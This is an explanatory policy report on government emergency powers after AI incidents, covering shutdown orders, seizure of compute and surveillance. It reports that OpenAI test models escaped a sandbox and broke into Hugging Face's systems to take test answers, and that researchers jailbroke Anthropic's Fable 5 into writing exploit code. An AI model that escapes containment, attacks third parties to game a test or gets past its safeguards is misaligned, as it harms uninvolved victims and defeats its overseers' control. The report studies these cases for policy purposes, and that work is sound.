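# Emergency powers and civil liberties in responding to a major AI incident

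## What is a major AI incident, and what are emergency powers?

A major AI incident is an event in which an AI system, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, causes or threatens mass harm to people, essential services or the economy. Emergency powers are those a government may use only in a crisis, without some of the procedures or limits that normally bind it. After a major AI incident, a government might take over computers, order a model or data centre to be shut down, or monitor communications far more widely than usual. Any of these steps might save lives, but they would also restrict civil liberties, and past emergencies give reason to ask whether such powers end when the crisis does.

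There is no agreed threshold for mass harm. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which discusses Chinese policy, sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at death, injury or property loss on the scale of a major natural disaster. The most serious incidents under AI laws in California, New York and Illinois involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). A long regional power cut could meet the damage threshold without killing anyone.

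### Three kinds of incident

Misuse means that a person uses a working system for harmful ends. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The police can pursue the users, and the government can order the company that runs the model to close accounts or withdraw the model. Such an order works only while no one else has the model. The paper also considers a foreign attacker who steals a model. The attacker can then run the copy elsewhere, whatever the developer does.

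In a malfunction, the system does its job badly without anyone intending harm. For example, software that balances a power grid might misread demand, or a hospital's triage system might send the wrong patients home. The obvious recipient of an order is the service's operator, since a utility or hospital can often switch the software off and go back to older methods. If the same fault occurs in hundreds of places at once, the next recipient is the supplier.

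Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, adds that the consequences must be unintended and potentially catastrophic. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 has a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this definition. A law that used RAND's definition would allow emergency powers in far more events than one that used the stricter definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the term already appears in Californian law and in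 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although policymakers share no workable understanding of what it means.

After a loss of control, the government would first order the developer to stop the system, which it may be able to do on its own machines. If copies are running elsewhere, the government has to turn to the owners of whatever the system needs to keep running. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power supply, factories and autonomous robots.

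Real incidents may not fit neatly into one category. Gruetzemacher uses "accidental" loss of control for a case in which many automated systems interact too fast for people to stop them from draining energy or financial markets, but this could equally be called a malfunction. Officials may also have to act before they know which kind of incident they face, and therefore whom to give orders to.

### Compute, weights, training and inference

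Training an AI model is a long computation on large numbers of specialised chips. It produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) can use the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference.

Each emergency power targets training, inference, data centres, model weights or users. An order to stop training delays the next model but leaves the current one running. An order to stop inference can stop harm in progress, but it also cuts off every customer who relies on the same model for ordinary work. Officials can find and seize data centres because they are large and fixed in place. Weights are files, so seizing one set of machines leaves any other copy intact, which is why Wasil and colleagues treat protecting weights as part of emergency planning. Surveillance acts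 indirectly, through the people who rent compute or send requests to a model.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

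The incident began when OpenAI (2026) tested how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards that normally block such work. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They ran in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. Covino and colleagues date their escape to around 9 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the models attacked Hugging Face, a likely place to find the answers to the test, and took test solutions from its database instead of working through the exercises. Nobody appears to have instructed them to do so.

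Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion with the help of their own AI tools, shut the agents out and rebuilt the affected machines. The attack ended two days after they detected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The company also reported that when its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on its own machines. A government that restricts models during a crisis could likewise prevent other defenders from using them to analyse attacks.

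OpenAI was slower, although its disclosure credits its own security team with discovering the activity. Employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Reuters reporting that Forlini (2026) cites in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. By then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an account of the technical report that OpenAI released in August, describes an earlier security alert, on 27 June, about agents moving through the company's network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.

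The authorities seem to have heard of the intrusion from the victim before the developer understood what had happened. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard of it, according to *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026). The exact date of that notice was still unknown at the end of July. The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Rozen, 2026). On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI to brief them too, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

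This was not a mass disaster, since nobody was hurt, no essential service failed, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the models it offers the public. Later figures suggested a deeper breach. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models had got into four accounts on other companies' services. It is debatable whether this was a loss of control under RAND's definition, and it hardly qualifies under the stricter one because one company's security team stopped the attack within days.

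The full extent of what OpenAI's agents did may still be unknown. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September a German researcher found that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI saw evidence that the probing succeeded or was part of the July attack. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered the 13 May event. OpenAI's employees also learned that their own AI was responsible for an attack on RubyGems, a software repository, only after an outside group had found the activity.

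### What makes a power an emergency power

Emergency powers loosen the requirements a government normally has to meet before it can order a company to do something. A regulator that wants a product off the market usually has to give notice, state its reasons, apply published criteria and hear the company's objections. With emergency powers, an official typically has to declare an emergency first, but can then act immediately and justify the action later. The statute granting the powers tends to name a broad aim, such as public safety, and leave the choice of means open. Warrants, consultation and hearings may come afterwards or not happen at all. The powers are supposed to be temporary, lapsing when the emergency ends or on a date fixed by a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or power unless the legislature renews it.

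A legal power can function as an emergency power without being called one. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the US government used export-control law in June 2026, without following any formal process, to give the AI company Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with a directive that took two of its models offline. The safeguards that legislatures attach to declared emergencies, especially expiry dates, do not automatically apply when a power is used this way.

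Three powers matter most after an AI incident. One is seizure, in which the state takes chips, data centres or model weights, or directs how they are used. Seizure limits property rights, and it can harm people unconnected to the incident, because many customers rent space in the same data centre.

A shutdown order is a government order to stop, suspend or slow an AI system or the facility that runs it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Such orders affect speech and access to information because people use these models to write, publish and look things up. An order aimed at one dangerous use also ends the lawful uses.

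Surveillance could mean collecting records of who rents compute, logging what people ask a model, or inspecting network traffic. It affects the privacy of users, including those who are not suspected of anything. All three powers affect due process, the right to know the case against you and to contest it before an impartial body. This protection is weakest when the government acts in secret or within hours.

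### What governments lack

Research on preparing for AI emergencies is new and consists mostly of scenarios and proposed frameworks, so it can reveal gaps in a plan but can't show that the plan would work. The studies consistently find that governments are short of information, clear authority and rehearsed plans.

The July incident is a fair test of the existing reporting rules. Covino and colleagues note that US federal law does not require companies to report incidents with models they use only internally. California gives the largest developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's emergency office. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that this requirement did not apply, because the law requires injury, death or catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold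 and Llerena read the law a little differently. In their reading, one category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit that behaviour, and as far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not designed a test to provoke an attack on a real company. They still think the incident arguably did not have to be reported, because so little harm followed that the greater risk would be hard to show. Even a compulsory report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

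A stricter reporting law would leave another gap, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Somani and colleagues observe that detection depends on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with AI companies' employees, a hotline with trained staff, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. An inspector at OpenAI in June might at least have asked why the test was still running after the alert. Such measures intrude on a few companies in ordinary times, but they could spare the public a broader emergency order, because a government that knows which system is at fault can target that system instead of a whole network.

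Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Wasil and colleagues want the US government to settle which agency does what, since an AI emergency could involve several departments. Gruetzemacher tries to match the response to the danger. For a system that actively works against human control, the mildest measures are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next class covers cutting off networks and compute, and the most severe extends to shutting down the power supply and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. For accidental cases, the response is automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange.

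Gruetzemacher acknowledges that either of the two higher classes would do extreme harm to society, and that power outages could affect life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher also argues that officials should not relax containment until they have eliminated the threat, because dormant copies might start up again. But proving that no copy survives anywhere may be very hard, so a government that followed this advice literally could keep its emergency measures in place indefinitely.

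The lack of plans and practice is the easiest shortage to fix. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks, and called for written plans, regular drills and triggers fixed in advance. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, puts more emphasis on a nimble approach, built on policymakers' awareness and a speedy response, because the scenarios are so uncertain. Fixed triggers limit what officials can do in a crisis nobody foresaw, while a nimble approach in practice gives them wide discretion. Some rehearsal has begun. RAND ran four simulated meetings of the president's senior security advisers on an AI crisis, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). China has gone further in its written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks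 and epidemics.

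## What happened when the US government halted two AI models in June 2026?

A month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the US Commerce Department sent OpenAI's rival Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw two frontier models (models among the most capable of their time) worldwide. No disaster had occurred, but officials feared that users could bypass one model's safeguards. They acted under export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. The episode is a useful case for studying how a shutdown order might work and what happens when a government improvises one.

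### From a jailbreak to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

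Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee in July. He testified that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

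A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. With some weeks' notice, the company might have built identity checks and kept its American customers, though the supposed danger would have continued in the meantime.

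Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, to a list of organisations that the government had approved. A letter quoted by Fortune (2026) called them "certain trusted partners". On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Mythos remained limited to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on which other partners could have it.

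### How dangerous was Fable?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter instead emphasised the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The two concerns are connected if a foreign service could use the jailbreak to get Mythos's abilities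 out of the public product.

Some of what Anthropic has published supports that worry. The company describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model behind a set of filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful abilities at once.

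Anthropic denied that the Amazon researchers had found anything of the kind. On 12 June it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

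Anthropic has the stronger case on the published evidence. Its tests are specific and others could repeat them, but they come from the company with the most to lose. The government published no comparable analysis. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department. Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a higher opinion of Fable's defences than the order suggests. Anthropic's comparison can't show whether the next jailbreak would have been worse.

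The order led to a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Whether a request would have achieved the same without an order depends on whether Anthropic had already refused one, which is disputed. Four House members asked Lutnick on 18 June when officials first raised the problem, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it before the formal directive, in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026).

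### How export law became a shutdown power

The authority starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and know-how, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who gives a controlled design to a French colleague in California has exported it to France.

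The bureau normally introduces a new control through public rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft and invites comment. It can avoid that delay by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter to Anthropic was new in its breadth because it covered every foreign national.

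Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this provision covers only certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter applied equally to Canadians and Germans. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The other provision permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Both provisions authorise the government to require a licence, backed by criminal and civil penalties, but not to switch off a product. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to something Anthropic did every time a foreign user typed a prompt.

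Is that an export at all? The answer depends on what is supposed to have crossed the border, and Rozenshtein separates three candidates.

Model weights are the easiest case for export controls, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Fable's customers, however, never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. A licence requirement for weights alone would have mainly affected the company's foreign staff, and, as Rozenshtein observes, it might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

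The government could instead treat particular outputs as exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. If Fable wrote working attack code for a user abroad, that answer might well qualify. This theory targets the actual danger, but it doesn't fit the letter well, because Lutnick named the two models, not any category of output. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that most of the outputs in question did not exist yet, and the bureau's position is that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

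The legal case is weakest for remote access, which is what the order actually stopped. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though programmers can, with much labour, work back from them to the source code. This analogy is good so long as distillation is also laborious, but it would weaken if distillation became easy.

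In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House would have had little reason to create a power that Commerce already had. This is decent evidence but hardly conclusive, because legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber does not determine how a court would read the 2018 act. If the bill became law, Commerce would have a much stronger legal basis for repeating the June order, at least against users abroad.

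Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the legal backing is novel and uncertain. But both find the law strongest when applied to model weights and doubtful when applied to ordinary use of the models. A lawful order limited to weights would have left Fable running.

The obvious alternative was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions after declaring a national emergency. It would also have fit poorly, partly because it exempts "informational materials" to protect the free flow of ideas. The export law that Commerce chose has a narrower exception, for software already in wide circulation. In this respect, the emergency statute protects speech more than the ordinary export statute does.

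Anthropic complied before any judge had ruled on these questions. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a model through the cloud is not a release of technology. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. An essay in Just Security, written before the letter, had predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a plausible basis in statute. Instead, the models were offline for more than two weeks and came back through negotiation. A company losing customers every day has good reason to settle with the department that can restore its product, even if it thinks it would win in court.

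### Reasons, standards and an end date

The letter to Anthropic did not give specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. The House members, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked Commerce to say by 26 June whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for emerging technologies, and if not, on what basis it could skip that process. Kessler partly answered these questions when he testified to the committee in July. He said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does.

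The government gave no public standard for why these two models were too dangerous and others were not. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to halt a model, almost no developer could release a new one. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was already fighting the company in court, so some observers suspected retaliation. That suspicion may be wrong, but publishing the reasons would have been the simplest way to dispel it, as Just Security suggested at the time.

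Anthropic had no formal hearing before the order took effect. The order had no expiry date and, according to Cyber Security News, was to last until the bureau sent another letter revising or rescinding it. It therefore lasted only a short time because of bargaining.

The need for speed excuses some of this. If the jailbreak had been as grave as Sacks believed, inviting public comment while attackers used it would have been absurd. That is a reason to hold the hearing afterwards, within days, but it doesn't explain why officials could not publish a summary of their reasons or set an expiry date for the order. Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Its statement supported letting the government block unsafe releases, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed two days before the letter, but called for a transparent and fair statutory process.

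### The cost to users and defenders

Most people probably lost little, since they had had Fable for three days and could go back to an older model. The loss of Mythos was more serious because its partners used it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that its removal stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the decision baffling, because the same administration had been willing to relax controls on advanced chips for China and was now shutting out close allies. Nobody seems to have measured the damage, for example by counting the flaws that went unrepaired in those weeks. The order was meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it took a leading defensive tool away from people who were preventing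 them, while the models that could reproduce the Amazon findings stayed on the market.

Foreign governments also took the halt as a lesson about depending on other countries' technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Days earlier, the White House had issued a security memorandum insisting that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security remarked that the Commerce Department then made Anthropic cut off AI systems on which allies depended.

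### Is the voluntary framework a licensing system?

The June letter contrasts with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance.

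OpenAI, the next company with a model to release, showed GPT-5.6 to federal agencies, and two White House offices asked it to hold back the general launch. On 26 June it released the model to only around 20 companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI complained in public that such a process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and others, and should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted."

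The official was formally right that no rule obliged OpenAI to wait. In practice, though, a company's choice depends on what it expects to happen if it declines, and Kessler came close to spelling this out in July. When a Democratic congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer strays from the path that the executive order lays out.

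Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about both cases, in a letter that Senator Mark Warner's office released on 4 August. They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, and cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that the government could not be passive. But they objected to unpredictable restrictions. They argued that customers would hedge by adopting Chinese models, and reported that shares in one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June order. That rise is suggestive, though share prices move for many reasons. The senators' nine requests included the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, the legal authority for them, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

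That deadline passed without a public framework. The White House had finalised the document in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the autumn, the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

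Adam Conner, a technology-policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that these steps amount to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step creates such a regime. But he argues that the export order turned every later request into an implied threat, so the government now decides in effect who gets a new model early and when the public may have it. He imagines a president secretly naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other, which no published rule would prevent. When Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments.

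The view extends beyond the administration's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the framework an involuntary system of preapproval, and its author had said the same when Trump signed the order. Even "licensing" may be too generous a word, because an ordinary licensing law specifies what applicants must prove, how long a decision will take and where they can appeal, and the companies have no public equivalent. The argument rests on only two cases, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a developer that refused a request without consequences would weaken it considerably.

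The testers' independence is also in doubt. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department, but a White House office recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the centre's findings are used to justify the next shutdown, the people who want that shutdown should not also supervise the tests.

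## Can a government seize computing power or take control of an AI company?

The June order stopped Anthropic from serving its customers, but the company kept its chips, staff and model weights. In a worse emergency, a government might want to take control of these, either because it needs thousands of chips to analyse an attack or because it wants to keep a reckless developer away from a dangerous system. US law already lets officials require a cloud company to serve them before other customers. Their authority to seize a data centre or run a company is much weaker.

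People use the word "seizure" for four acts. Officials can take physical possession of a data centre, as President Truman's government did with steel mills in 1952. They can leave the owner in charge but order it to serve the state before its other customers. They can freeze property, so that the owner keeps the title but needs permission to sell, move or use it. Investigators can also take machines and copy files as evidence.

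The government normally needs a judge's approval in advance only when it seizes evidence. Under the Fourth Amendment, investigators must show probable cause, and the warrant must describe what they may take. A warrant could cover a copy of a rogue model's weights or the servers that ran the model. It would not entitle the government to use those servers for its own purposes, and it is little help after a malfunction if nobody suspects a crime.

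### Ordering a company to serve the state first

The main statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Title I gives the government a priority power and an allocation power. To use the priority power, an agency attaches a rating to a contract, and the company must fill that contract before its ordinary ones. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the act's workhorse and notes that agencies regularly use it for defence procurement, including software and IT services. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* mentions proposals to use it for cloud computing in a crisis, or to make chipmakers serve the government ahead of private buyers.

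After a major AI incident, a rated order would probably be the government's safest legal way to get compute. For example, the Department of Homeland Security could order the use of 10,000 chips from a cloud provider to search for copies of an escaped model. The provider would keep its building and be paid. Other customers renting those machines, including any hospitals or newspapers, would have to wait.

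The allocation power goes much further, letting the president decide who gets materials, services or the use of facilities, and on what terms, whenever he judges that this would help national defence. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. After an AI disaster, it might reserve scarce chips for the companies restoring a power grid. The Institute for Law & AI also describes a bolder use, in which the government would allocate chips only to developers that meet safety requirements and order the others to prioritise something other than dangerous models. This would use a law meant to increase production to restrict it. The institute calls the idea unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely.

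Both powers depend on a link to "national defense", a phrase that Congress has repeatedly widened. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy operations. According to Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure protection after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. An AI incident that blacked out a region would easily qualify. It would be harder to invoke the act against a model that had deceived its developer in a laboratory but had not yet hurt anyone. Mehra objects to using the act against threats that have not materialised. Mehra also objects to President Biden's use of it to speed up baby formula production, arguing that the shortage had no direct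 connection to national security.

The president must meet a further condition to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. Advanced chips might well meet this condition, but it is hard to apply to a service such as answering prompts because it refers to materials.

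The pandemic is the best recent guide to how presidents use Title I in a crisis. President Trump directed General Motors and General Electric to make ventilators, and both he and President Biden used the act to speed up vaccine production. These were mostly orders to produce more of something. Sources disagree about whether either president used the allocation power. Rozenshtein writes that both did, to redirect medical supplies, while the Institute for Law & AI says nobody had used it since the Cold War. The institute's claim seems too sweeping, because the federal rule that restricted exports of masks and gloves in April 2020 had the word "allocation" in its title. But that rule gives a court little help in deciding what the government may demand of a company that runs an AI model.

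Section 705 of the act also lets the president, without a warrant, obtain records by regulation, subpoena or other means and inspect premises. Biden used this section in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that required developers to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. Mehra considers that an overreach because the act exists to secure the supply of goods. The Institute for Law & AI finds the public arguments against the order legally dubious, though it concedes that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. The objection that AI threats are speculative would carry less weight after a disaster, when investigators would be asking about harm that had already happened.

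### An act that expires on 11 December

Most of these powers are about to run out. Congress let them expire on 30 September 2025 and renewed them in November until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). It later extended them to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the draft text for part of a stopgap funding law, moves the date to 11 December, and the president signed the law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. By the end of November, Congress had not agreed what would follow. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a senator who expected another stopgap until February or March, which could also extend these powers.

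Mehra recounts that Congress let the act lapse in 1990, so it was not in force during the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush imitated parts of it by executive order. Some provisions remain in force during any lapse, including one that protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to pause or slow their training runs together.

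A bill in the House, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the DPA until 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use the priority power only after declaring a national emergency or a natural disaster, or after the health secretary determined there was a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by August. A separate text submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. Neither change would hinder the government much after a catastrophe, when a president could readily declare an emergency. They would matter more in a contract dispute like the one in February.

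### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

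Rozenshtein argues that the legality of such an order depends on what the government demands. If the government wanted the same Claude with fewer contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could respond that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted version to anyone. The act's regulations help Anthropic somewhat, because a business may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Yet the allocation power lets the president set conditions, and Rozenshtein thinks its broad wording arguably favours the government.

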